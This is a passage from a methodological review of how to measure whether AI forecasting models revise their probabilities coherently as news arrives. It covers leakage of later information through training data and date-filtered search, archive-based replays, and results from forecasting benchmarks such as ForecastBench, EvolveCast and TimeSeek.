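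Checking a model's reasoning for later knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Models trained to reason gave explanations free of later knowledge 98.8% of the time, yet their scores differed more between the two sets of questions than other models' scores did (0.097 against 0.067). The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, common topics in forecasting tests, where it closed only a third of the gap.

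Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, tried changing the model's internal state instead. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, on Google's Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen model. They gave the models old prediction-market questions and looked for features that were more active when a model chose the market's favourite at the time, or when it chose the eventual outcome instead. Strengthening a feature linked to time awareness made the models less likely to name companies' later takeover targets or drugs that were not yet public. Adjusting the features linked to knowledge of the outcome had no useful effect.

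Neither kind of adjustment reliably changed the answers to the market questions. Merchant and Levy suspect that the models have no record of what people expected at the time, so even a model that stops relying on the outcome can't recover the old forecast. Coherence tests need those old forecasts. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

Hiding names works poorly too. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) removed company names, people and dates from financial news, then asked models to pick the right company out of four from the same sector. Three commercial models picked correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. Most questions about politics would be even harder to disguise. None of these methods is a good substitute for questions that the model can't have seen.

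### The months before the first query

Even when a model's training data can't include the outcome, they usually end months before the first query. In Tao and colleagues' test, the reported cutoffs ranged from January to March 2026, and the questions opened in mid-September. The model can get information about the months in between only through search, and gathering it may take several query dates.

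Suppose a bill had a 0.30 chance of becoming law when the training data ended in January, and a committee vote in March raised it to 0.60. In July, the search returns recent articles that don't mention the vote, so the forecaster answers 0.30. In August, the search returns a longer article on the bill's history that does mention the vote, and the forecast rises to 0.60. The tester records a revision of +0.30 in a month when nothing happened to the bill. If a minister gave a speech about the bill that month, the forecaster will seem to have reacted strongly to the speech.

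On a single question, this doesn't violate the martingale property, because the forecaster didn't know about the vote in July. But it can create drift across many questions. A model whose knowledge stops in January may assume that governments, prices and league tables are still as they were then. If the search corrects that assumption gradually, forecasts on many questions will keep moving in the direction of the changes.

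The model may also mistake old news for new. In one case from Tao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 read undated pages about a 2018 win as if they described the upcoming game between the same two American football teams. The error disappeared at the next query, which caused a large forecast revision unrelated to new events.

To control for this, the tester can prepare a background file covering the period from the cutoff to the first query date. On that date, the forecaster answers once without the file and once with it. The difference shows how much the forecast changes when the forecaster is given the missing background, and the series starts with the answer that used the file. The tester should also label every article with its publication date, and check whether later revisions follow articles published since the last query or older ones that the search had not returned before.

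### Search results from the future

Testers often rely on a search engine's date filter to keep later pages out of a replay. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked two of these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they searched for pages from before its opening date, retrieved roughly 100, and had a language model grade them for later information. With Google, at least one page contained a strong hint about the outcome for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed it for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's grades matched human grades about three-quarters of the time on a sample of 134 pages.

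The filters rely on a page's recorded date, but the page may contain newer content. A database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. The absence of an event can also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

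El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or answers. Because these questions were chosen for their leaks, the average effect on all questions would be smaller. Tao and colleagues found a similar problem with newer search services. After 60 of their questions had settled, they repeated old queries with date filters on. The results from one service, Exa, nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions.

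Goel and colleagues give an example of this happening in the middle of a series. On the simulated date of 30 January 2026, their agent used the Brave search service to look for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics, with the date range set to end that day. Brave returned a wiki page dated 9 January, but the page's preview listed all three medallists from the race, which took place on 8 February.

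The effect of a leaked answer depends on which dates the forecaster sees it. If it appears on one date and not the next, the forecasts might be 0.50, 0.95 and 0.50 before the question resolves at 1. The movement of this series is 0.655 and its uncertainty reduction is 0.25, so X is 0.405. The forecaster therefore looks as if it severely overreacts, though it would look stable if the answer leaked on every date.

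Search results can also reveal later events even when the pages themselves contain nothing new, because later events affect how old pages are ranked. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic.

### Using an archive

An archive avoids these problems if its contents and its search method both predate the events being forecast. Goel and colleagues gave their agents a stored collection of news articles and added each day's articles as the simulated date advanced. Their search tool ranks passages with a model whose training finished in mid-2025, months before the events in the test, so those events can't influence the ranking.

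For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The archive returns only material older than the query date, even when a model opens a comment thread or an author's history. This date check doesn't affect what a model learned in training, so the researchers also used models that were older than the questions.

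Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, by up to 23%. But it made predictions worse on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart that week. Models without search usually predicted NO and were usually right, while those with search treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence for YES. If a forecaster using this archive drifted towards YES and then fell back, the cause might be Reddit rather than the model. Coherence results from an archive therefore apply to the model and the archive together, so the test is worth repeating with a different kind of source.

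*Hindcast*'s question selection also makes it unsuitable for a drift test. About 83% of the Yes/No markets in its pool resolved NO, but the final set has 106 that resolved YES and 110 that resolved NO. A forecaster that always answers 0.17 would be calibrated on the whole pool but would show a mean revision of +0.32 at resolution on the balanced set.

Search results saved during a live test can't contain information from after the query date, whatever dates the pages carry. Tao and colleagues paid only about $130 for all 14,377 requests over two weeks. For archives that rely on publication dates, Dehkordi and colleagues sensibly treat an article that gives only a date as available from the end of that day, and they leave out stories that publishers keep updating.

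Saving the search results also protects against changes in the search service. The four services that Tao and colleagues compared returned mostly different pages, with about 80% of the addresses appearing in only one service's results. Switching services changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, whereas the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.027 when given the same results. Changing services halfway through a series could therefore disturb it more than changing models.

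### Updates to the model or its prompt

Paleka, Goel and colleagues note that nearly all providers label their model versions and leave the weights unchanged after release, but the system prompt can still change. At the time they wrote, Anthropic reportedly told the model in the Claude app's system prompt that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. If a company adds a sentence like that during a test, forecasts on every question about US policy could change on the same day.

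A silent model update can make forecasts jump on many unrelated questions at once, and not always in the same direction. Suppose an update makes the model hedge less, so that forecasts of 0.30 become 0.19 and forecasts of 0.70 become 0.81. If half the questions start at each level, the mean revision is zero, but the update lowers X by about 0.045 on every question. The tester should therefore plot both the average revision and the average size of revisions for each query date. Major news can cause a similar jump, but usually only on the questions it affects.

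A control set can separate the two explanations. Before the test, the tester saves about fifty complete prompts, including their articles, and sends the same text on every query date. As with a same-day placebo, the prompts contain no new information. If each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average change across fifty prompts has a standard error of 0.01, so a common shift of 0.03 would be three standard errors. The tester should also check whether the spread of the answers has changed, in case an update has made the model more or less confident.

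Preventing updates is better than detecting them. The tester should request a dated model version through the developer interface rather than use a chat app, and should write the whole prompt. With an open-weight model, the tester can also keep a copy of the model and control the software that runs it.

### Splitting a revision into its parts

If the model and the search results change at the same time, the tester can estimate how much each contributed to the change in forecasts with a crossed design, which runs the old and new models on both the old and new article files. To separate news from changes in the search, the tester also uses a third file that contains the old file plus only the new results published since the last query.

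Suppose a forecast rises from 0.40 in July to 0.62 in August, and the provider replaced the model in between. The tester gets these answers:

| | July's file | July's file plus articles published since | August's search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| New model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

News raised the old model's forecast by 0.07 and the new model's by 0.06, an average of 0.065. Unlike the middle file, August's search results omit some July articles and include older ones that July's search missed. These differences raised the old model's forecast by 0.08 and the new model's by 0.06, an average of 0.07. Switching from the old model to the new one raised the forecast by 0.10 on July's file and by 0.07 on August's, an average of 0.085. The three averages add up to the full revision of 0.22, less than a third of which was a response to news.

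Averaging over the orders is necessary because the new model had a larger effect when it had less to read. The answers also contain sampling noise. With ten draws per cell and a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.02, so the split for a single question is imprecise. Averaging over 200 questions reduces the standard error to about 0.004, even with only two draws per cell.

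If the new model's training data extend into August, its answer on July's file may already reflect later news. The tester will then attribute too little of the change in the forecast to news and too much to the new model. The tester can check for this by asking both models the question without any articles, or avoid it by choosing a replacement whose training data end before the series begins.

For the coherence test, the tester should never subtract one model's forecast from another's. On the changeover date, both models answer from the same cumulative file. The old model's answer ends its part of the series, and the new model's answer begins the next. In the example, if the old model answers from July's file and then the middle one, its last revision is from 0.40 to 0.47, and the new model starts at 0.56. The tester leaves out the jump from 0.47 to 0.56. Each remaining revision comes from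 one model with nested information, so the tester can add the revisions' contributions to X as usual.

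## Experiments that give models new evidence

The most direct way to study how a model responds to news is to ask it a question with and without a news item and compare the two answers. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos did this in EvolveCast, a test with 1,613 pairs of questions and headlines, and concluded that language models respond far too little. Experiments in which models forecast the next number in a series mostly suggest that they respond too much.

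### One headline against the crowd

The EvolveCast questions are yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that each drew at least 100 individual forecasts. The model answers each question twice. The first prompt gives the day the question opened as today's date. The second includes the headline and gives its publication date as today's date. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos compare the change in the model's probability with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast between the same two dates. They use the crowd's forecast rather than the outcome because a good forecaster should often still be uncertain at that stage.

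The experiments covered three small reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its much larger R1. For each, they also included a matching model without that training. Every change in a forecast counts as up, down or still, and directional agreement is the share of pairs in which the model's change and the crowd's fall into the same category. In a simpler version of the task, the model gives no probabilities and only chooses whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all.

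The table shows directional agreement for the two larger reasoning models.

| Model and task | Latest headline | All headlines so far | Latest headline and the crowd's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, probabilities | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 8 billion, probabilities | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 7 billion, direction only | 0.47 | lower | 0.46 |
| 8 billion, direction only | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

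Choosing a category at random would give 0.33, so even the best model barely beat chance when it had to state probabilities. The models without reasoning training did worse than chance, at 0.22 to 0.26. Models did much better when asked only for the direction. Giving them all the headlines in order did not help, and the larger models then more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had not changed.

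The last column suggests that much of the problem lies with these particular models. A model that copied the crowd's forecast would have followed all of the crowd's larger moves, but the two models agreed with the crowd slightly less often when they could see its forecast. Models this small seem to have trouble using anything in the prompt. In Tao and colleagues' replay, by contrast, the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash made revisions about as large as the market's, although noise may have inflated the model's revisions.

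### Does EvolveCast show under-response?

A score below chance also suggests a problem with the measurement. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, but even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. If the crowd's forecast rises by 0.03 and the model sensibly answers 4 both times, the model is marked wrong. An answer in the wrong format received the lowest possible score. If that meant a 1 on the ten-point scale, a wrongly formatted second answer would look like a sudden loss of confidence.

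Each probability was also a single draw at a temperature of 0.6. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.14. That would add 0.02 to the mean squared gap between the model's change and the crowd's, and the measured gap was only 0.023 to 0.027. Noise could therefore explain most of the disagreement, but it can't explain changes that are too small, because it makes changes larger on average.

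It is harder to say whether the changes were too small. If the crowd moves by 0.10, a model that doesn't move and one that moves by 0.20 have the same squared error, and directional agreement ignores size. The clearest sign of caution comes from the direction-only task, where the two larger models strongly favoured "still" when they saw one headline. A better test would regress the model's change on the crowd's change. A slope below 1 would indicate under-response, and noise in the model's answers would not bias the slope.

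Even a slope below 1 could arise without any fault in the model. The crowd's change reflects all the news since the question opened, which may be six months' worth, while the model is given only one headline. Supplying all the headlines narrows this gap but doesn't close it, since people on Metaculus read whole articles and each other's comments.

The model's training data may also have included the news already. The questions opened after October 2023, but DeepSeek did not release its models until January 2025. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos argue that comparing two answers from the same model largely cancels the effect of its training data. But if that data included the news itself, the first answer already reflects it, and the headline gives no reason to change the forecast.

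They also pass the crowd's forecast through a formula that leaves 0.50 unchanged but turns 0.90 into 0.70 and 1.00 into 0.73, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.90 counts as only 0.20. This should make under-response harder to find, at least for forecasts above 0.5. They define the crowd's figure as its probability for the correct outcome, but the model's as its probability of YES. Unless their code corrects for this difference, the crowd's changes are reversed relative to the model's on every question that resolved NO.

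### How fast the crowd moves

The Metaculus crowd forecast may itself respond slowly to news, because it combines many people's latest answers and they don't all update at once. Suppose a hundred people have answered 0.40 and the news justifies 0.60. If thirty of them update on the first day, the average rises only to 0.46. Metaculus has generally used a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and a median might not move at all until more people update.

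EvolveCast is especially sensitive to such delays. It uses each Metaculus comment to find news articles from the week before, then takes the crowd's forecast from the day each article was published, when the crowd has hardly had time to respond. A model that interprets the headline correctly could therefore disagree with a crowd still reacting to older news.

However, the crowd's slowness doesn't account for a model's under-response. If the crowd moves less than it should, a model that moves even less falls short of the right response by more than the gap between them. Slowness better explains cases where the model and the crowd disagree about direction.

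We have little evidence on how slowly the crowd updates. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos cite its calibration, reporting that about half of the observed frequencies fell within the 90% interval around perfect calibration. About 90% should fall within it if the crowd is perfectly calibrated, so this is weaker support than it may seem. Calibration is also little evidence of speed, since a forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring most of the news. A smooth series of forecasts doesn't prove that the crowd is slow either. The steadily falling forecast discussed in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* could be the correct response to time passing without the event. To test whether the crowd is slow, one would need to regress its revisions on its previous revisions over many questions, including those that resolved early.

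### Beliefs that harden during reasoning

The Martingale Score tests for the same kind of fault over a much shorter period. He et al. had models reason about a question and had a second model, GPT-4o, assign a probability to each step of the reasoning. The score is the slope from regressing the change in probability on the starting probability. They call a positive slope (hardening) "belief entrenchment".

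The experiments used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post views for others to argue against, and papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR. The model had to accept or reject each paper. Six models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. In some runs, the model was told to argue only for its existing belief (a one-sided prompt) or to consider that it might be wrong (a self-critical prompt).

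With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. The three negative slopes all came from paper reviews under the one-sided prompt, which should have produced the most entrenchment. These are the slopes for forecasting:

| Model | No extra prompt | Self-critical prompt | One-sided prompt |
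|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.074 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |

The slopes apply to each step, so even small ones add up. At 0.031 a step, a gap of 0.30 between the probabilities for two questions would grow to about 0.41 after ten steps. The prompts mattered less outside forecasting, and the averages over all three subjects hardly differ (0.075 with no extra prompt, 0.072 with the self-critical one and 0.082 with the one-sided one). Debate seems to help, since none of the 18 debate slopes in forecasting was significantly different from zero.

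It isn't clear whose beliefs the ratings measure. GPT-4o is told to give its own probability after each step, as an independent observer, so the slope partly reflects how GPT-4o responds to an argument. GPT-4o also sees all the steps at once. If the conclusion influences its ratings of the early steps, those ratings will already be shifted toward it, and even coherent reasoning will appear to harden. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of two human raters at 0.72 and 0.88, but that agreement can't confirm a drift of a few hundredths. Random errors in the ratings would have the opposite effect, hiding some hardening.

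Combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. Always answering 0.50 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. In step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero went with a score just under 0.25 and a slope of 0.04 with a score above it, so the comparison is between forecasters with almost no skill. The one-sided prompt could also have worsened both the slope and the Brier score, although the association between them remained when He and colleagues controlled for the prompt. They are inconsistent about paper reviews, reporting a positive association in every setup but later saying that they did not demonstrate one for the reviews.

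A forecast that hardens (moves away from 0.5) within a single run, with no news arriving, may not harden from one date to the next. Suppose the evidence supports 0.60, but the model's reasoning raises its forecast to 0.70 each time it answers. Its forecasts may show no drift from month to month. But only 60% of such questions resolve YES, so the final revision, from the last forecast to the outcome, averages −0.10. Reasoning that pushes forecasts away from 0.5 can therefore appear in a series as drift back towards it.

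### Forecasting the next number

A tester who uses an artificial series of numbers can calculate the right response to each new value. Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) designed such an experiment for people, and two groups have since given it to language models. Each value in the series equals the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, called the persistence, plus a random shock. Past values are useless for forecasting when the persistence is 0, and the latest value is the best forecast when it is 1.

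Gao and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B forty past values and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two periods. They asked again after each new value, which gave them an earlier and a later forecast of the same number. When they regressed forecast error on forecast revision, the slope was negative at every level of persistence, which they interpret as overreaction. They ran the model at temperature zero, so any noise contributing to these slopes would come mainly from irregular responses to slightly different lists of numbers.

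The slope is also a poor measure of how much the model overreacts. Suppose the persistence is 0, so the right forecast is always the long-run average, but the forecaster adds a fraction k of the latest value to both its forecasts. If x is the latest value and w the one before it, the revision is k(x − w) and the overreaction adds −kx to the error. The regression slope is then

−k² / 2k² = −0.5,

whatever the value of k. A forecaster with a negligible k of 0.01 gets the same slope as one with a k of 0.60. The slope of −0.456 that Gao and colleagues found at this level therefore doesn't tell us whether the fault is large enough to matter.

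Telling the model in the prompt that it was a sophisticated rational investor left the slopes almost unchanged. Describing extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it had little effect at a persistence of 0, where the slope went from −0.456 to −0.438, but a larger effect at a persistence of 1, where it went from −0.260 to −0.150.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a measure that does show the size of the fault. They showed models graphs of such series and calculated the persistence implied by the models' forecasts. One period ahead, the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true value. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash behaved as if the series were more persistent than they were, particularly when the true persistence was low. All six models are old, but the result shows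 that overreaction isn't a fixed property of language models.

The three larger models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five periods ahead, but this may be less serious than it looks. The effect of a value shrinks by the same factor every period, so Bini and colleagues estimated persistence by taking the fifth root of the weight that the forecast gave to the latest value. If the true persistence is 0.2, the right weight is practically zero, but a weight of just 0.03 would imply a persistence of 0.50. More surprisingly, the larger models' one-period forecasts got worse when the prompt described the type of process and stated that its persistence was a fixed number between 0 and 1, without giving the number.

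The overreaction is easier to judge with real stock returns. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B twelve months of anonymous returns and asked it to forecast the next month's. An extra 10 percentage points in the latest month raised the forecast by 3.9 points. The warning about extrapolation reduced this effect to 2.3 points, while the instruction to be a rational investor increased it to 4.3. Last month's return is a very weak predictor of next month's, so even 2.3 points is far too much.

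### How both faults can occur

A model could overreact to numbers and underreact to headlines if it revises its forecast by a similar amount whatever the strength of the evidence. For example, a revision of about 0.10 after every relevant item would be too large for a rumour that justifies 0.02 and too small for a resignation that justifies 0.30. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found a similar pattern in betting and options markets.

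In Bini and colleagues' experiment, the smaller models overreacted most when the latest value carried the least information, which fits this explanation. Gao and colleagues' slopes also weaken as persistence rises, but noise would cause that too, because it makes up a smaller share of the large revisions that highly persistent series require.

The form of the evidence probably matters too. In a number series, the latest value is on the same scale as the answer, so the model can stay close to it. Gao and colleagues encouraged this by asking for changes from that value. A headline about a resignation contains no number, so the model has to work out how much the news should change the probability. In EvolveCast, the direction of the change was much easier for the model than the size, which suggests that small models struggle to estimate the size.

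The two sets of experiments also used different models and different standards, so the contrast may not be real. A tester could check by giving one model clues of known reliability. If the forecast starts at 0.50 and a clue pointing to YES is right 55%, 75% or 95% of the time, the correct new forecasts are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. A model that answers 0.65, 0.73 and 0.82 overreacts to the weak clue and underreacts to the strong one. These two faults can cancel out in excess movement, so excess movement is worth calculating separately for quiet and eventful periods.

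### Keeping a written belief

One possible fix is to make the model write down what it believes and why. In Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the model keeps a short record of its probability, its confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. At each of up to ten steps, it chooses a search, reads the results and rewrites the record. This imitates Bayes' rule only loosely, since the model simply writes a new probability each time, and Murphy acknowledges that the results may not meet the requirements of proper Bayesian inference.

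Murphy tested the method on 400 past questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Half of them came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these the prompt included the market price or crowd forecast. The table gives Brier scores for this half, converted from the index he uses.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
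| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Repeating the price or crowd forecast given in the prompt would have scored 0.034. Without the record, all three models scored worse than this, so the record may help the Gemini models partly by keeping them from moving too far from that forecast. Results on the other half of the questions, about series such as share prices, fit this explanation. There the record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from about 0.149 to 0.143 and made no clear difference to Flash's. Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 didn't benefit, and suggests that the record might also lead to better searches.

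The record doesn't guarantee smooth updating. In one run on the question about WorldAtlas.com and the "Gulf of America", the probability started at 0.50, fell to 0.05 after the first search and rose to 0.65 after the second. It stayed there for seven steps, then dropped to 0.28 in the final answer. The last search had found nothing decisive, but the model had finally put together two clues that the site used static maps. The reasoning was good, but the movement was 0.70 while uncertainty fell by only 0.05. However, a single run can't show incoherence.

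A written record could also replace a growing file of old articles. Murphy tested this on 100 further questions by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro only its latest record and search results at each step, instead of the full history. On the 92 questions with complete results, the shorter version did slightly better, by 2.4 points on an index from 0 to 100, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 4.4. The result suggests the record keeps most of what the model needs, at least over ten steps on a single day.

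Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the answer were YES and if it were NO. The program added 0.5 to both ratings, then added the logarithm of their ratio to the log-odds of the forecast. A result rated 8 for YES and 4 for NO moves a forecast from 0.50 to 0.65.

Search results repeat one another. Three articles about the same event, each with ratings of 8 and 4, would raise the forecast to 0.87. Murphy therefore multiplied every logarithm by a fraction. The best-performing version used 0.35, which brings the forecast in this example back to 0.66. In Augenblick and Rabin's model of updating, this is a β of 0.35, which means deliberately underreacting to each item. The fraction compensates for repetition on average, but it would also weaken evidence that is new. On 80 questions, this version had a Brier score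 of about 0.117, better than the starting forecasts' 0.136 but worse than the written record's 0.088, even though Murphy chose the fraction using the same questions.

All of these updates happened during research for a single forecast date. A tester could carry the record from one date to the next, but mistakes would carry over too, as they did in the notes about Norway's interest rates.

### Training away drift

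Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property without any outside news. According to *From Drift to Coherence*, they used simple artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and found that language models violated the property. They concluded that the models can't in general be regarded as Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* applies the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

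In the main demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B answers the same common-sense question repeatedly, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. The model's own answers add no new information about the question, but they may still change its probabilities. Coherence requires only that the changes average to zero. Suppose the model gives option B a probability of 0.40. If choosing B raises that probability to 0.55 and choosing another option lowers it to 0.30, the average is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.40, which matches the original probability. If the two new probabilities are instead 0.60 and 0.35, the average is 0.45, so the model has drifted towards B without new information.

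The average probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers drawn independently from the same model removed most of the early drift. *From Drift to Coherence* suggests that these answers summarise the model's uncertainty. It also describes fine-tuning that penalises the early drift, and reports that its methods made the probabilities more coherent and better calibrated without reducing accuracy.

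The experiment measures whether the model's probabilities agree with its earlier ones, not with the facts, so the improvement in calibration doesn't follow from the lack of drift. For example, a model that always gives 0.90 to the wrong answer has no drift but is poorly calibrated.

Training against drift is also riskier for a forecaster that reads news. In this experiment, no new evidence arrives between answers, so a model can avoid the penalty by never changing its probabilities. If it learned to keep them fixed even after relevant news, such as a minister's resignation, its forecasts would look coherent but become less useful.

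Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by training on correct forecasts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples from artificial series, each paired with the best possible forecast, so the model could learn how much to respond as well as when not to. On new series, the slopes of error on revision were no longer significantly different from zero. For stock returns, where nobody knows the best forecast, they trained on the returns that actually followed, and the model learned to expect small reversals instead of continued gains. News forecasters could also learn from outcomes, but each question has only a yes or no outcome, which is weak evidence of how far any one headline should have moved the forecast.

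## Benchmarks that repeat forecasts as events unfold

Public benchmarks test language-model forecasters over time in two ways. Some issue new questions every round, which keeps the answers out of the models' training data. A model's July and August forecasts then concern different events, so there are no revisions to study. Other benchmarks ask the same forecaster the same question again as events unfold, and only these produce forecast series.

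ForecastBench is of the first kind. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in autumn 2025 it issued 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half generated from data series such as share prices.

A score on such a benchmark can change even when the forecasts stay the same. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published files, tracks the score of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Their score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. The score fell because the benchmark rescales every score by the difficulty of its whole pool of market questions, and the pool had become harder.

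Four other benchmarks repeat their questions. Prophet Arena, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, and TimeSeek, by Lee and colleagues, take questions from Kalshi. TruthTensor, which Shahabi, Graham and Isah (2026) describe for the company Inference Labs, uses Polymarket. FutureSim, built by Goel and colleagues, replays news from early 2026.

| Benchmark | Same question again? | When | Earlier answers in view | News | Market price | Released |
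|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | New set each round | Every two weeks | No | None | Shown on one leaderboard, hidden on the other | Forecast files |
| Prophet Arena | Yes | Each time half the remaining time has passed | No | One search by GPT-4o, shared by all models | Shown | A subset of 100 events |
| TimeSeek | Yes | At 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the market's life | No | The model's own web search, or none | Hidden | Markets and code |
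| TruthTensor | Yes | Regularly, for example daily | Past trades and open positions | Optional feeds | Shown | Public platform, no series in the paper |
| FutureSim | Yes | Daily, if the agent chooses | Last forecast and notes | Dated archive | Not supplied | No series announced |

The ForecastBench row describes only the organisers' own models, because outside entrants may use any tools. A market question can stay open for years, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Such a question could appear in more than one round, so the files may happen to contain some series of forecasts on the same question. TimeSeek is the closest of the five benchmarks to a test with stateless queries, because its models see neither the market price nor their earlier answers.

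### How accurate the forecasters are

In autumn 2025, superforecasters still led ForecastBench with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters. According to Dominus, it also said that a system called Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. On the August leaderboard, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The institute tested the difference, found a p-value of 0.41, and described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

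Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the comparison is between a steadily improving machine and people who forecast once, two years earlier. The machine and the superforecasters also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison.

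A second objection is that models can copy the market price. On ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes the price from about ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the price in the prompt. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by always submitting that price, on an index where the maximum is 100 and answering 0.50 to every question scores 50.

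| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Organisers' models without the price | 51.5 |
| Organisers' models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Almost all the apparent skill of the organisers' models on these questions comes from the price, and they would have done better by repeating it unchanged. But copying can't explain Cassi's score, which is above what even the newer price would have scored. The superforecasters also had the price, and some mention it in their explanations.

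It is less certain that any forecaster beats the market price. Dominus tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters are both significantly better, by about 0.02 in Brier score. Omitting the correction is reasonable for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Still, the lower ends of their 95% intervals are only 0.006 and 0.002 above zero. Parity with the market therefore looks plausible, but the evidence would also fit both forecasters being slightly better.

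Copying would also let a model pass a coherence test, and Prophet Arena and TruthTensor both show prices as well.

Accuracy is much lower when forecasters have to supply the possible answers themselves. FutureSim uses open-ended questions, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister, and an agent can name up to five answers with a probability for each. GPT-5.5, the best of the five models tested, ranked the right answer first in its final forecast for about a quarter of the 330 questions. In 27.4% of its wrong final forecasts, it gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.5. Goel and colleagues removed questions they considered too easy, so these figures don't describe everyday questions.

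### Falling behind the market

TimeSeek tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets that closed between October 2025 and January 2026. At each of the five checkpoints, each model forecast once with web search and once without, for 15,000 forecasts in total. Lee and colleagues compare each model with the market price at the same moment, using a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score) / (market's Brier score).

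A positive value means the model beat the market. The table shows two of the strongest models. The rows without search come from subtracting the reported effect of search.

| Model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | −0.022 | −0.319 | −0.676 | −0.981 | −2.212 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
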